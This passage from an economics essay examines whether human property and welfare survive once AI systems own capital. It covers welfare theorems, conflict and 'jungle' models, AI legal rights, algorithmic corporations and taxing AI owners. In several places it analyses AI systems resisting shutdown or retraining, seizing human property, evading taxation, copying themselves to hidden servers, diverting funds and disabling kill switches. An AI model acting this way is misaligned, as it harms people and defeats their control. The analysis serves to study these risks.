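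The theorem also assumes that someone can make the transfer. Coles and Hammond doubt that charity is an adequate substitute, because each donor would rather leave the cost to others. AI owners that cared about people might have the same problem if they had no way to coordinate.

### When AI welfare does not count

So far, an AI's loss has counted the same as a person's. If only people count, the outcome that leaves them 9.4 plots is extremely wasteful, because they could have all 100 without loss to anyone whose welfare matters.

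The proof of the first welfare theorem no longer works in this case, because AI systems' wealth can fund a change that helps people, and the AI systems' losses do not count against that change.

Even on this view, the resources AI systems use to make things for people are a cost of production, and only those they use for their own ends are wasted. In the land example, all the resources they use are wasted, because they make nothing that people want. The zero-consumption equilibrium in Ely and Szentes's model is also inefficient, but because buyers cannot tell good machines from bad ones.

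### Perrier's two theorems

Perrier's paper of April 2026 puts the question of who counts into the first welfare theorem itself. It gives every AI one of four labels:

| Label | What the AI does | Does its welfare count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | what its technology determines | no |
| Delegate | chooses on someone else's behalf | no |
| Agent | makes its own economic decisions | yes |
| Welfare subject | may do anything; it counts on grounds such as sentience | yes |

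People's welfare always counts, and an AI's may count too. The welfare of everyone who counts depends on their goods, their rights over their own choices, and the institutions around them. A competitive equilibrium is efficient for all of them if seven conditions hold. If every AI is a tool, rights are constant and verification is complete, this result reduces to the ordinary first welfare theorem.

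Perrier's paper of June 2026 also gives seven conditions for the second theorem, under which prices, transfers and an assignment of rights can bring about a chosen efficient outcome. Several of them match the conditions for the first theorem.

| | First theorem | Second theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Institutions settle this before trade | The answer stays the same wherever it matters |
| Rights | Each has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection | Institutions secure any right that goods cannot replace |
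| What AI systems want | Delegates serve the people they act for, or those people's budgets account for the difference | If an AI's preferences vary with context, a stable rule selects the ones that count |
| Manipulation | Nobody changes others' beliefs or wants without paying for it or following rules | Nobody upsets the planned outcome this way between the transfers and trade |
| Verification | Markets price quality, origin, liability and alignment | Institutions can detect any departure that affects welfare |
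| Markets | Everyone takes prices as given, and tools use fixed amounts of resources | Some set of prices can support the chosen outcome |
| Remaining condition | Everyone who counts always wants more | Copying and self-modification are irrelevant, have a price or follow rules |

Meeting all the conditions listed for the first theorem is sufficient for an equilibrium to be efficient. The seven conditions listed for the second are necessary, but only for the standard method of proof, so another method might succeed where that one fails. An economy could also meet all seven and still fail to reach the chosen outcome.

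The April paper also proves a limit on the harm a mistaken objective can do when an AI acts as a delegate. Suppose an AI shops for a person within that person's budget. If its objective never differs from the person's welfare by more than 1, on a common scale, the person loses at most 2, because the AI might overrate the purchases it chooses by 1 and underrate the best ones by 1. The limit is useful only if somebody can measure the difference, which is hard when the objective comes from training on imperfect feedback.

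The land example shows why stable preferences matter for redistribution. Suppose AI systems earn 47 and transfer a third of a unit of compute to people, which would be just enough for 10 plots. Before trade begins, the AI systems modify themselves to spend 60 percent of their budget on land instead of half. Rents rise and people get only about 8.1 plots. A transfer of six plots would protect people from this change, but not if somebody persuaded them to want compute so much that they rented out land they needed.

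Institutions outside the model assign the labels in the April paper and the welfare weights that replace them in the June paper, and neither paper derives that assignment. The June paper takes no position on whether any AI has moral status. It also assumes the transfers are made before trade begins, so it does not explain why AI owners would accept them.

The April paper says that an AI need not count merely because it acts autonomously. But none of its four labels clearly fits an AI that owns land, spends its income on itself and does not count. An "agent" counts by definition, and a delegate's spending belongs to somebody else's budget. If a modeller labelled the AI systems in the land example as tools, the theorem would treat their 90.6 plots as fixed. No feasible alternative could then give people more land, so the outcome would be efficient even though most of the land benefited nobody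 who counted. If AI owners have no welfare, the theorem therefore cannot identify the most important waste.

### Whether AI consumption is welfare

The case for counting AI consumption begins with the way economists usually infer what is good for a person from that person's choices, without first settling whether the person is conscious. The same method would attribute welfare to an AI that has consistent preferences and makes trade-offs within a budget. An economist who rejects this conclusion has to say what people have that the AI lacks, and the answer will probably come from philosophy or the science of consciousness.

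Perrier cites work that treats the moral status of advanced AI as an open question. Ignoring AI systems that can suffer or enjoy things could harm enormous numbers of minds, but providing for machines that feel nothing could leave people without land and food.

The strongest reason to doubt that gains to AI systems matter for the systems' own sake is that making choices does not seem to be enough. A corporation has a budget and pursues goals, but most people would not regret a factory closure for the corporation's own sake. In the models where AI systems take most of the output, their "utility" is a way to predict what they will buy, and the predictions would be the same if they felt nothing.

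An AI's preferences may also be a poor guide to its welfare. The June paper considers AI systems whose choices fit different sets of preferences in different contexts. The April paper argues that satisfying a preference someone induced is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed freely. This argument might discount all of an AI's preferences, because developers shape them through training. But upbringing and advertising shape human preferences too, and the difference may be one of degree.

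Even if an AI had welfare, consumption might add little to it. More electricity could let the AI run faster without making its life better, and rights or stable institutions might matter more to it. Counting the AI's welfare would then not justify counting everything it uses as a benefit.

Pareto efficiency is badly suited to such uncertainty. In the June paper, an AI's weight can be anywhere from zero to one, but any weight above zero puts the AI among those who must not be made worse off. An institution that gave AI systems a weight of 0.001 would call the outcome with 9.4 plots efficient, just as it would if they counted fully, although the same outcome would be grossly wasteful at a weight of zero.

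Adding up weighted utilities avoids that jump, but the division of land then depends heavily on the number of AI systems. Suppose a planner gives people the logarithm of their land as utility, and gives AI systems half the logarithm of their land plus half that of their compute, which matches how each spends. If we ignore the 10 plots that people need to survive, the planner gives people about 67 plots when the weights are equal and there is one AI system per person. With 100 AI systems per person, people get 2 plots, or about 17 if each AI system has a tenth of a person's weight. Anyone who wanted more land for AI systems could then get it by making more copies.

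The case for keeping people alive depends much less on these numbers. In the land example, AI systems that earn 47 can prevent every human death by giving up 0.6 plots of the 90.6 they use. A planner who gave AI welfare considerable weight could still consider that a small loss, unless AI systems vastly outnumbered people.

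## Whether human property claims hold

Nearly all the results so far assume that people keep what they own until they sell or spend it. In the land example, people die because AI systems outbid them for the rest of the land, but they still own their 4 plots when they die. Patient owners compound their wealth for centuries without anyone taking it. Trammell and Patel's predictions about inherited fortunes also depend on courts enforcing claims of any size indefinitely. If enforcement is weaker, people can lose their wealth however much they save.

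### Small losses every year

Suppose people lose a fraction x of their wealth each year because of theft, fraud or courts that fail to act, while AI systems lose nothing. If both sides are equally patient and earn equal returns, the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth after t years is its starting value times

(1 − x)^t

After 100 years, the ratio falls to 37 percent of its starting value if x is 1 percent, and to 0.6 percent if x is 5 percent. A loss of about 3 percent a year lowers the ratio as much as the gap between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96.

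It also matters where the lost wealth goes. In the table, people start with 99 percent of all wealth.

| Yearly loss | Human share after 100 years if the lost wealth disappears | Human share after 100 years if AI systems get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 36% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.6% |

AI systems own so little at first that stealing 1 percent of human wealth nearly doubles their holdings in a year. Theft by AI systems therefore threatens the human share far more than waste or ordinary crime on the same scale.

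The loss works like a lower return, so people with logarithmic utility would not change the fraction they save. If they have a discount factor of 0.96 and earn 10 percent, their wealth grows by 4.5 percent a year when the annual loss x is 1 percent, but by only 0.3 percent when x is 5 percent.

### What it costs to guard property

These figures take the loss rate as given. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) instead derive the security of property from people's choices. Agents in their model divide their resources among production, offensive weapons to take property, and fortifications to protect it. Grossman and Kim focus on a possible equilibrium in which nobody puts resources into weapons and all claims are fully secure.

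A simpler calculation than theirs shows how this could happen. People own wealth V and spend F on defence. AI systems see how much people have spent and then spend G on attack. People keep the fraction

F / (F + θG)

where θ (theta) is the strength of a unit of attack compared with a unit of defence. The first unit that AI systems spend on attack wins them θV/F, so attacking does not pay once F is at least θV. With wealth of 100, and each side trying to end up with as much as it can, the results are:

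| θ | People spend on defence | People keep | People's wealth after defence costs | AI systems' gain after attack costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 56 |

Up to θ = 0.5, people buy complete security, and nobody attacks. Above that, complete security costs more than it is worth, so people spend less on defence and accept losing part of their wealth. Better AI could raise or lower θ, since people could also use AI to defend themselves, though they would then depend on their AI defenders staying loyal.

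Property can be secure in this calculation without any law, but at θ = 1 the two sides together spend half the wealth on fighting over it. They would have 50 each if they agreed to divide it equally and not to arm, but either could then gain by arming in secret. *Competing for Claims to Property* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1995) compares several ways of settling such disputes, in which the winner takes everything or the two sides sign a contract to divide the resource, with or without trade in other goods.

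Skaperdas and Syropoulos also count uncertainty and the difficulty of selling among the costs of insecure property. If the interest rate is 5 percent, land that earns a secure rent of 1 a year is worth 20. If the owner has a 5 percent chance of losing the land each year, it is worth about 10. People who had to sell land to live would get this lower price long before anyone took the land.

### When the strong choose first

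Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, drop enforcement altogether. Agents have a strength ranking instead of endowments, and any agent can take whatever it likes from a weaker one, though each can consume only up to some limit. An allocation is an equilibrium if no agent both wants a weaker agent's goods and is able to take them.

The equilibrium is what results if the strongest agent chooses the best goods it can consume, then the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Suppose AI systems act as one agent that is stronger than people, and the economy has 100 units of a single good. Whatever people owned beforehand, the AI systems take 60 units and leave 40 if they can consume at most 60, and they take all 100 if they can consume up to 150.

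Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this outcome is Pareto efficient, as market outcomes usually are. In one of their examples, money and strength produce the same allocation. Merchants want one house each, and the owner of the houses wants only gold. The merchant with the most gold gets his favourite house, and the next richest gets his favourite of the rest, as if they had chosen in order of strength.

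In a market, a transfer can help the weak. In the land example, transferring 0.6 of a plot moves the economy to another efficient outcome, in which everyone survives. In the jungle, a stronger agent can take the transfer back, so the outcome changes only if the strength ranking changes. With two agents, there are only two possible rankings.

People have their 40 units only because there is a limit on how much the AI systems take. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that without limits the strongest agent would take everything. They defend assuming a limit on physical consumption, but agree that the desire for wealth should not be expected to have one, since people also want wealth for influence and status. An AI that gathers resources to improve its chances of achieving its goal resembles a person who wants wealth for influence more than one who wants it for physical consumption.

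Even an AI with a firm limit could needlessly leave people with less. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the strongest agent may have several ways to produce what it wants, and no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for others. If an AI could put its solar panels on farmland or in a desert and did not care which, people might lose the farmland with no benefit to the AI. A small payment, or a little concern for people, would prevent this.

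In the model, the strong lose nothing by taking goods, and the weak cannot form an alliance. Relaxing either assumption would help the weak. A single AI might be stronger than any person but weaker than all people together, especially if other AI systems helped them. Rubinstein notes that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker side may hand over its goods without resistance. A long period without violence would therefore be poor evidence that human claims were secure.

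Property might also develop out of such a world without a regulator. *From Jungle to Civilized Economy* models agents who bargain in a jungle where chance plays a part, and finds that they divide goods according to the Talmud rule, an old method for dividing a bankrupt person's estate. With two claimants, the rule gives each side whatever the other does not claim and splits the rest equally. If people claimed all 100 units and AI systems claimed 60, people would get 70. Ordinary trade then starts from this division. But people would be unlikely to get such terms if AI systems were certain to win any fight.

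### Whether AI systems would need the same law

AI systems that own property will want to protect it from one another. Hanson has argued that people should care more about whether AI systems follow rules than about what those systems value. AI systems that invest and trade need a way to settle disputes, and the simplest might be to keep using the law that already covers people. If a court let one owner lose everything because it had become weak, every other owner that might weaken later would worry.

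The more people own, the more tempting it is to make an exception to property rights and confiscate their wealth. Suppose AI wealth grows by 10 percent a year, and confiscating all human property would make AI owners nervous enough to lower that growth to 9.9 percent. If people own 1 percent of all wealth, confiscation raises AI wealth once by about 1 percent, and the slower growth cancels the gain after about 11 years. If people own half, confiscation doubles AI wealth, and the slower growth takes about 760 years to cancel the gain. People's claims would be in most danger while they still owned a great deal but could no longer defend it.

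The argument fails if AI systems can confiscate human property without making their own less secure. They could easily limit confiscation to humans, because people and AI systems would be easy to tell apart. Governments have often taken the property of a wealthy but powerless minority while still protecting everyone else's.

Retired people are a more encouraging example. They own a lot and produce little, yet workers do not vote to seize their savings, because workers expect to retire one day, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise a seizure. AI systems might not care about people and might be very good at organising. They will never become human, but they may become outdated. An AI that expected stronger models to overtake it would have a reason to support a rule protecting the property of the weak, though it might prefer one that covered only old AI systems.

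Shared law protects human property, but this protection depends on AI systems being numerous, roughly equal and unsure of their future strength. A single dominant AI, or many copies with the same goals, would have much less need for property law.

### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if AI systems could own property. They start with a game between people and AI systems whose aims conflict. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own plans.

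| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| People ignore AI systems | people 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The result is the same for any payoffs ranked in the same order.

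Salib and Goldstein blame current law for this situation. A company that owns an AI can delete it, retrain it and keep everything it earns. An AI that spends time on its own goals wastes its owner's money, so the owner has good reason to replace it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

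A legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either. Such a right benefits AI systems only by making people worse off, so AI systems would doubt that people would respect it for long. People who expected AI systems to grow stronger would also be tempted to attack while people could still win.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations do. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as one where people provide computing power and an AI designs a vaccine. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and an attack would prevent any future ones.

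Adding a yearly gain from trade, g, to the original game shows how much trade must be worth to keep the peace. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 2,000 more than leaving it alone. With a discount factor of β, all present and future trade is worth g/(1−β). Peace is therefore the better choice if g is above 80 when β is 0.96, or above 20 when β is 0.99. The patience that helps AI systems outgrow people also gives them more reason to stay peaceful. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack in this version, so each side must also trust the other to hold back.

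Trade protects people best when they have something that AI systems cannot take. If AI systems wiped out human chip engineers, they would lose the engineers' skills, but they could still use the engineers' land and data centres. The argument that trade protects people is therefore much stronger for people who work than for people who live on what they own, as everyone would have to if wages fell to zero.

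Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, which can threaten people but would run a serious risk by attacking. They accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might not need people or have any reason to fear them. They still expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for a long time. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that g stays above 20 or 80.

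Property rights for AI systems also have a drawback, which is that they let more patient AI systems gradually gain a larger share of wealth. In the earlier example, AI systems owned half of all wealth after 149 years. If people instead faced a 1 percent risk each year of losing everything, they would have a 22 percent chance of still owning anything by then. People could be better off accepting a slow, legal decline in their share if doing so removed most of that risk, but nobody has estimated how much it would remove.

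### Losing property by legal means

AI systems would not need to break the law to take income from human owners if they could influence the law. Suppose that AI systems in the land example earn 32 units of compute. People then have 11.6 plots, which is more than the 10 they need to survive. If the government then taxes away all land rent, at the same rate for every owner, and gives the money to AI systems, people end up with only 7.9 plots and die as a result.

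AI systems own 96 percent of the land and pay 96 percent of the tax, but they get all of it back. A tax of 43 percent of rent would be enough to push people below 10 plots. In Coles and Hammond's model, the revenue from such a tax went to people and kept everyone alive. Whether the tax saves people or kills them therefore depends on who receives the money.

AI systems cannot vote, and people would have strong reasons to oppose such a law. But AI systems could still affect legislation by advising officials, persuading voters or paying for campaigns. A government that raised nearly all its revenue from AI businesses might also put those businesses' interests first. Some people might support high taxes on idle owners for other reasons, such as resentment of families with enormous inherited fortunes, without expecting AI systems to get the money.

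More fundamentally, present-day property law might not survive at all. A title deed protects its owner because judges, police officers and ultimately soldiers enforce it. If AI systems did those jobs, human owners would depend on their willingness to keep enforcing human claims. It would be strange if AI systems became far more capable than people in every way and still left this arrangement alone for centuries. People might also change their minds about property once machines produced nearly everything.

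This doubt is persuasive about the very long run, but it does not show that claims would fail soon or all at once. AI systems built to obey the law might keep enforcing human property claims even when they could ignore them. The security of property would then depend on how well developers had trained the systems, and economic models that take preferences as given cannot determine how well that training would work.

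### What the law allows in 2026

Salib and Goldstein write that, under current law, AI systems have no legal rights or duties and belong to the companies that create them. An AI cannot make an enforceable contract, so its trading partner can refuse to deliver without penalty. The AI's owner can also take whatever it earns from a bargain.

Company law offers a partial way around this. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which software can govern through a consensus algorithm, but Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software could control a legal entity through private agreements. It also cites the scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects criminals to benefit most.

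Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its human owners, who would normally risk only the money they had put in.

The proposal is meant to establish whom to hold responsible when a swarm of short-lived copies causes harm. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and its AI manager could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as authority to spend up to $100. Banks and customers would check these permissions against the registry. Any action taken with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's own, whichever copy took it.

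Arbel and colleagues expect this to give AI systems a reason to behave well. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and a court could seize both if its A-corp broke the law. An AI that copied itself to a hidden server would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. Some might sell to it anyway, so Arbel and colleagues eventually want laws that require AI agents to register and businesses to check that the agents they deal with are registered.

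They also argue that a large number of A-corps would help defend the legal order, because A-corps that profited from trade would have a reason to act together against an AI that tried to seize power. This is a stronger version of the shared-law argument. Because people would own the A-corps, a rule that abolished human ownership would make every A-corp's legal position uncertain.

Critics might object that A-corps would speed up the transfer of economic control from people to AI systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the income from automation may go to a few AI companies. They add that people could still vote to keep AI systems out of critical sectors, or to let an A-corp grow only if it had a good safety record. This assumes that voters keep real power over the state, which is much of what the critics doubt.

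A-corps would not prevent diversion either. An AI manager with full permissions could spend the company's money on its own goals, and the payments would be legally valid. Competition might make this worse over time. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt and those that guard their resources to survive, but an A-corp can guard its resources well and still do little for its owners.

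Legally, an A-corp's wealth would remain human wealth, since its owners could take the assets as dividends and close it down whenever they liked. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. Without this salary, an AI would have little more to lose by resisting its owners than it does now.

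## Taxing AI owners to pay for human consumption

If AI systems owned their wealth outright rather than through an A-corp, people could not collect it as dividends, but a government could still tax it and give the revenue to people. Korinek and Lockwood work out how much the government should tax in the extreme case where a single AI owns all the capital and people have neither property nor wages.

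They place this case in the second of two stages. In the first, machines replace workers, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so a government can tax their purchases instead of their wages. In the second, AI systems use more and more of the output themselves. A tax on what people buy then leaves most of the economy untaxed, so the government has to tax capital.

The AI owner in the model could stand for an AI that gathers resources for its own ends. It could also stand for an AI industry whose few human owners already have nearly everything they want, so most of its earnings go into expansion.

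### Working out the rate

Output is AK, where K is capital, and it includes the capital that has not worn out. If A is 1.25, an economy that starts the year with capital of 100 ends it with 125, a net gain of 25.

The AI has logarithmic utility and a discount factor γ, so it spends the fraction 1 − γ of the 125 on its own ends. The government cannot tax that spending. It takes a fraction τ (tau) of the rest, and people consume the proceeds:

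c = τ·γA·K

The AI reinvests what remains, so next year's capital is

K′ = (1 − τ)·γA·K

The tax lowers the AI's return, but under logarithmic utility this doesn't change the fraction it spends. The government can therefore treat γA as given. It looks for the constant tax rate that gives people the most utility over all future years, where people also have logarithmic utility and discount the future by β. Their consumption in year t is

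c(t) = τ·γA·K(0)·[(1 − τ)·γA]^t

If we add up the discounted logarithms, the part of people's utility that depends on the tax rate is

ln τ/(1 − β) + β·ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year. The second is the cost of leaving less capital for later years. A small increase in the rate changes the two by equal and opposite amounts when

1/τ = β/[(1 − β)(1 − τ)]

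and the solution is τ = 1 − β. The AI's patience and the productivity of capital have dropped out, so the best rate depends only on how patient people are. A government that repeated the calculation in a later year would get the same answer, so it would have no reason to change the rate.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI's capital to a growing tree from which people take a harvest. A larger harvest now leaves a smaller tree, so every later harvest is smaller. In the table, the AI's discount factor is 0.96, so γA is 1.2, and the economy starts with capital of 100.

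| Tax rate | People consume in the first year | Yearly growth | People consume after 10 years | People consume after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 18.8% | 6.7 | 6,600 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 15.2% | 20 | 5,700 |
| 10% | 12 | 8% | 26 | 560 |
| 20% | 24 | −4% | 16 | 3 |

If people's discount factor is also 0.96, the best tax rate is 4 percent. People then consume 3.84 percent of gross output, which includes all the old capital. Of each year's new output, people consume about 19 percent and the AI spends 20 percent on its own ends.

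The simple answer depends on logarithmic utility. More generally, the best rate is

τ = 1 − β^θ·(γA)^(θ−1)

where θ is people's readiness to put off consumption, as in Angeletos's saving formula. Korinek and Lockwood think θ is probably below one, in which case people who expect to be much richer later want more now. With θ at 0.5, the rate is about 11 percent. People consume 12.7 in the first year instead of 4.8, but their consumption grows by only 7.3 percent a year, and after about 14 years they would have been consuming more under the 4 percent tax.

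### Growing richer without owning anything

At the 4 percent rate, people's consumption doubles about every five years, although they own and earn nothing, and their share of output never changes. In the earlier case, where people and AI systems competed as owners, people's share fell towards zero because the AI systems were more patient. A tax prevents this because it gives people a claim on a fixed fraction of the AI's capital, and they cannot gradually sell that claim.

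People even benefit when the AI owner is more patient. If the AI's discount factor were 0.99, it would spend less on itself, and human consumption would grow by 18.8 percent a year instead of 15.2 percent. People would benefit still more from an AI with linear utility, because it would postpone all its own spending.

People would do better if they owned the capital themselves, or if a nonprofit AI ran it only for their benefit. They would then consume 5 in the first year, and capital would grow by 20 percent a year. The difference is small at first, but after 50 years they would consume about eight times as much as under the tax.

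A government could get close to that result if it could tax what the AI spends on itself. A 90 percent tax on this spending would raise 4.5 in the first year and leave the growth rate at 20 percent, because it would take nothing from investment. Korinek and Lockwood accept that such a tax would be better, but they assume the government cannot levy it. That is reasonable if an AI uses its own machines for its own ends, since a tax office would struggle to tell that use from investment.

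Lasting growth also requires a high return on capital. The AI and the government each take 4 percent of the capital every year, so it has to earn more than about 8.5 percent to grow. With a return of 5 percent, capital and human consumption would both shrink by about 3 percent a year, and the formula would still give a 4 percent tax.

### What the government would have to measure

The 4 percent tax takes much more than a 4 percent tax on profits would, because it applies to everything the AI has left after its own spending, including its starting capital. It therefore works like a yearly wealth tax. In the example, it raises 4.8, while a 4 percent tax on the year's gain of 25 would raise 1.

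Corporate income tax is a possible starting point because it already applies to non-human owners. But firms can deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts roughly the ordinary return on capital that the new tax would have to reach. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also note that an AI running a company by itself could reinvest most of its surplus and report little taxable profit. They conclude that the tax would have to cover everything the AI accumulates.

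They advise against taxing chips and robots before then, because in the first stage such taxes would be unnecessary and would discourage investment. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, which had no part in the analysis.) In the second stage, they would tax only robots owned by AI systems. An AI could avoid this tax by holding its robots in the name of a cooperative human.

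Other proposed taxes would not reach an AI owner at all. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process, but leaves out the second stage on the grounds that it happens only in the most extreme forecasts. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to lose its effect once AI can do all essential work, because income would then go to hardware rather than software.

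Hardware is easier to find. Growiec and colleagues note that electricity meters already record much of the data an energy tax would need. They also discuss a proposal to make companies buy a permit before they build a robot or a computer, so that they would pay before they could hide the machine. Either approach would need agreement between countries, because otherwise AI owners could build wherever taxes were lowest.

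If the AI could hide a small share of its capital from the tax, that share would slowly grow. Suppose it hides 1 percent. Hidden capital grows by 20 percent a year and taxed capital by 15.2 percent, so after about 113 years half of all capital would be hidden. People would still get richer throughout, because taxed capital would keep growing. If the AI could also move taxed capital into hiding, people could lose the revenue almost at once.

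### Why an AI would pay

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, separates two versions of the second stage. In one, people still control the AI systems. This version doesn't worry him much, because most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever optimal tax theory recommends. He thinks these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit could outweigh the loss of investment. The case for them would be even stronger if the owners of AI had become enormously rich.

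Weinzierl also thinks discouraging investment would matter little in a world of abundance. In the harvesting model, raising the tax from 4 to 10 percent leaves people with a tenth as much after 50 years, which is some reason to disagree. But he may be right if people already have plenty by then.

In the other version, people are not in charge, and Weinzierl asks why the AI would "allow" them to tax it. Korinek and Lockwood don't address this in their equations, where the government sets a rate and the AI pays it. Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much once AI had so far surpassed people, and Growiec and colleagues say that redistribution policies would be irrelevant if AI systems stopped respecting human property.

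The model can at least be used to estimate how much the AI would gain by refusing to pay. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.96, permanently escaping a 4 percent tax is worth as much as multiplying its wealth by about 2.7. If a failed attempt cost it nine tenths of its wealth, it would refuse only if it thought its chance of success was above 70 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, escape is worth as much as multiplying its wealth by 57, and a 36 percent chance would be enough. The patient AI that is the best source of tax revenue therefore also has the most to gain by escaping the tax.

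A lower tax would make refusal less attractive. At 1 percent, the patient AI would need a 70 percent chance of success before it refused. A government unsure of its strength might therefore do better with a rate below 1 − β, even though people would consume less at first.

Some people in Weinzierl's position would reply that the government could build AI systems that want to pay. But if it can do that, it could probably also build AI systems that want nothing for themselves. That is the nonprofit case, and it leaves people better off.

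### When people need something scarce

The AK economy has no land or other fixed factor to slow its growth. Such a factor would also limit what the tax revenue can buy. Suppose AI systems own all 100 plots in the earlier land example, and people, who still want only land, live on a 4 percent tax on the AI systems' compute earnings. People can rent about 3.8 plots whether those earnings are 47 or 470, because rents rise as fast as the revenue. If they need 10 plots to survive, they would die even though their income, measured in compute, could grow without limit.

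A tax of about 11 percent on compute earnings would pay for 10 plots, and so would a 10 percent tax on land rent. An advantage of the rent tax is that it cannot reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a government could tax such rents at close to 100 percent without discouraging investment, and they give radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits as other examples. But true rents are hard to distinguish from returns on investment. The supply of rare earths looks fixed, for example, but companies may find more if searching is profitable.

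In his 2018 slides, Korinek had already identified the scarcity of fixed factors as the danger to humanity and listed three possible responses. The first is a regular subsistence income for everyone. To keep people alive in the land example, this income would have to rise with rents, so a government would need to promise the cost of 10 plots rather than a fixed amount of compute. Technology could make the promise cheaper by reducing what a person needs to live.

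The second is a "human reservation", or property that people hold under restrictions. A ban on selling land, for example, would stop impatient owners from gradually selling it to patient AI systems. The ban would have to cover long leases too. At a return of 1 percent, a 99-year lease is worth about 63 percent of the land's price, so an owner could give up most of the land's value without selling it.

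A reservation would protect people from rising rents better than an income would, and the government would only have to set it up once. But people would still depend on someone to enforce it, and it would not give them a share of growth in the rest of the economy.

The third response is to steer technology. Korinek and Lockwood think that steering it towards machines that help workers would no longer be effective once labour had lost most of its value, but that steering it towards making the goods people consume cheaper would remain useful. In the land example, this might mean growing food on less land. If people needed only 3.8 plots each year, the original 4 percent tax would be enough.

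### Owning the capital instead of taxing it

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare how much control different schemes for sharing capital income give people over the capital itself, leaving aside how the government raises the money. A basic income gives people the least control of the public schemes, since they influence firms only through the laws their government passes. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests for the whole population, can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends wherever a firm moves. Under universal basic capital, people hold the shares themselves.

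These schemes would prevent part of Korinek and Lockwood's extreme case, because an AI could not own everything if people kept a permanent stake. In the numerical example, a public fund would need about 36 percent of all capital to make people as well off over the whole future as the 4 percent tax does. People would consume only 1.8 in the first year, but the fund would grow by 20 percent a year. Such a stake would be much easier to acquire before AI systems owned most of the capital.

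The fund would also have to save as patiently as the AI does, or its share would shrink as ordinary human owners' shares do. A government could prevent this by limiting payouts, but people would then have less to live on in the early years.

Trammell and Ho add a more drastic scheme, in which each person owns some equipment and has a device that can shut it down or destroy it. These "kill switches" would let people withhold capital much as striking workers withhold labour. The switches would address Weinzierl's question directly, because an AI owner would lose something if it stopped paying. They would work only if the AI could not disable them or build replacement equipment without them. Trammell and Ho warn that such devices could be extremely dangerous if badly made.

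They also think that transfers might last without any of this. Rich taxpayers today fund a legal system that forces other rich people to pay, and each pays partly because the others would punish a refusal. Many AI owners might keep each other paying in the same way. But the arrangement could collapse after a shock or if the owners agreed to stop, and the single AI owner in Korinek and Lockwood's model would have no one to punish it for refusing to pay.

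People who received cash could also buy capital. Korinek and Lockwood's model does not allow this, since people consume all the tax revenue. If the government taxed only AI-owned capital, people would have a strong reason to save, because their own machines would earn 25 percent a year tax-free. By the logarithmic rule, they would want their consumption to grow by 20 percent a year, faster than the tax revenue, so they would invest part of each payment and become owners again. If the tax applied equally to everyone's capital, they would want their consumption to grow by 15.2 percent a year, the same rate as the tax revenue, and would save nothing.

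## Evidence on how AI systems choose, save and spend

Korinek and Lockwood give their AI owner logarithmic utility and a constant discount factor. Nobody can check such assumptions directly, because no AI yet owns capital as the one in their model does. Researchers have instead asked language models to choose between sums of money, gambles and states of the world, and a few companies have let AI systems run small budgets.

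An AI that spends money for a user acts for a principal, the person whose interests it is meant to serve. It can do this well without preferences of its own, and even an AI that has preferences might not keep any income. The models in which AI systems outgrow people require an AI that both has its own preferences and keeps what it earns.

### Whether a model's answers fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and the model had to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the chance of choosing x over y is

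Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much that utility varies between answers. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability.

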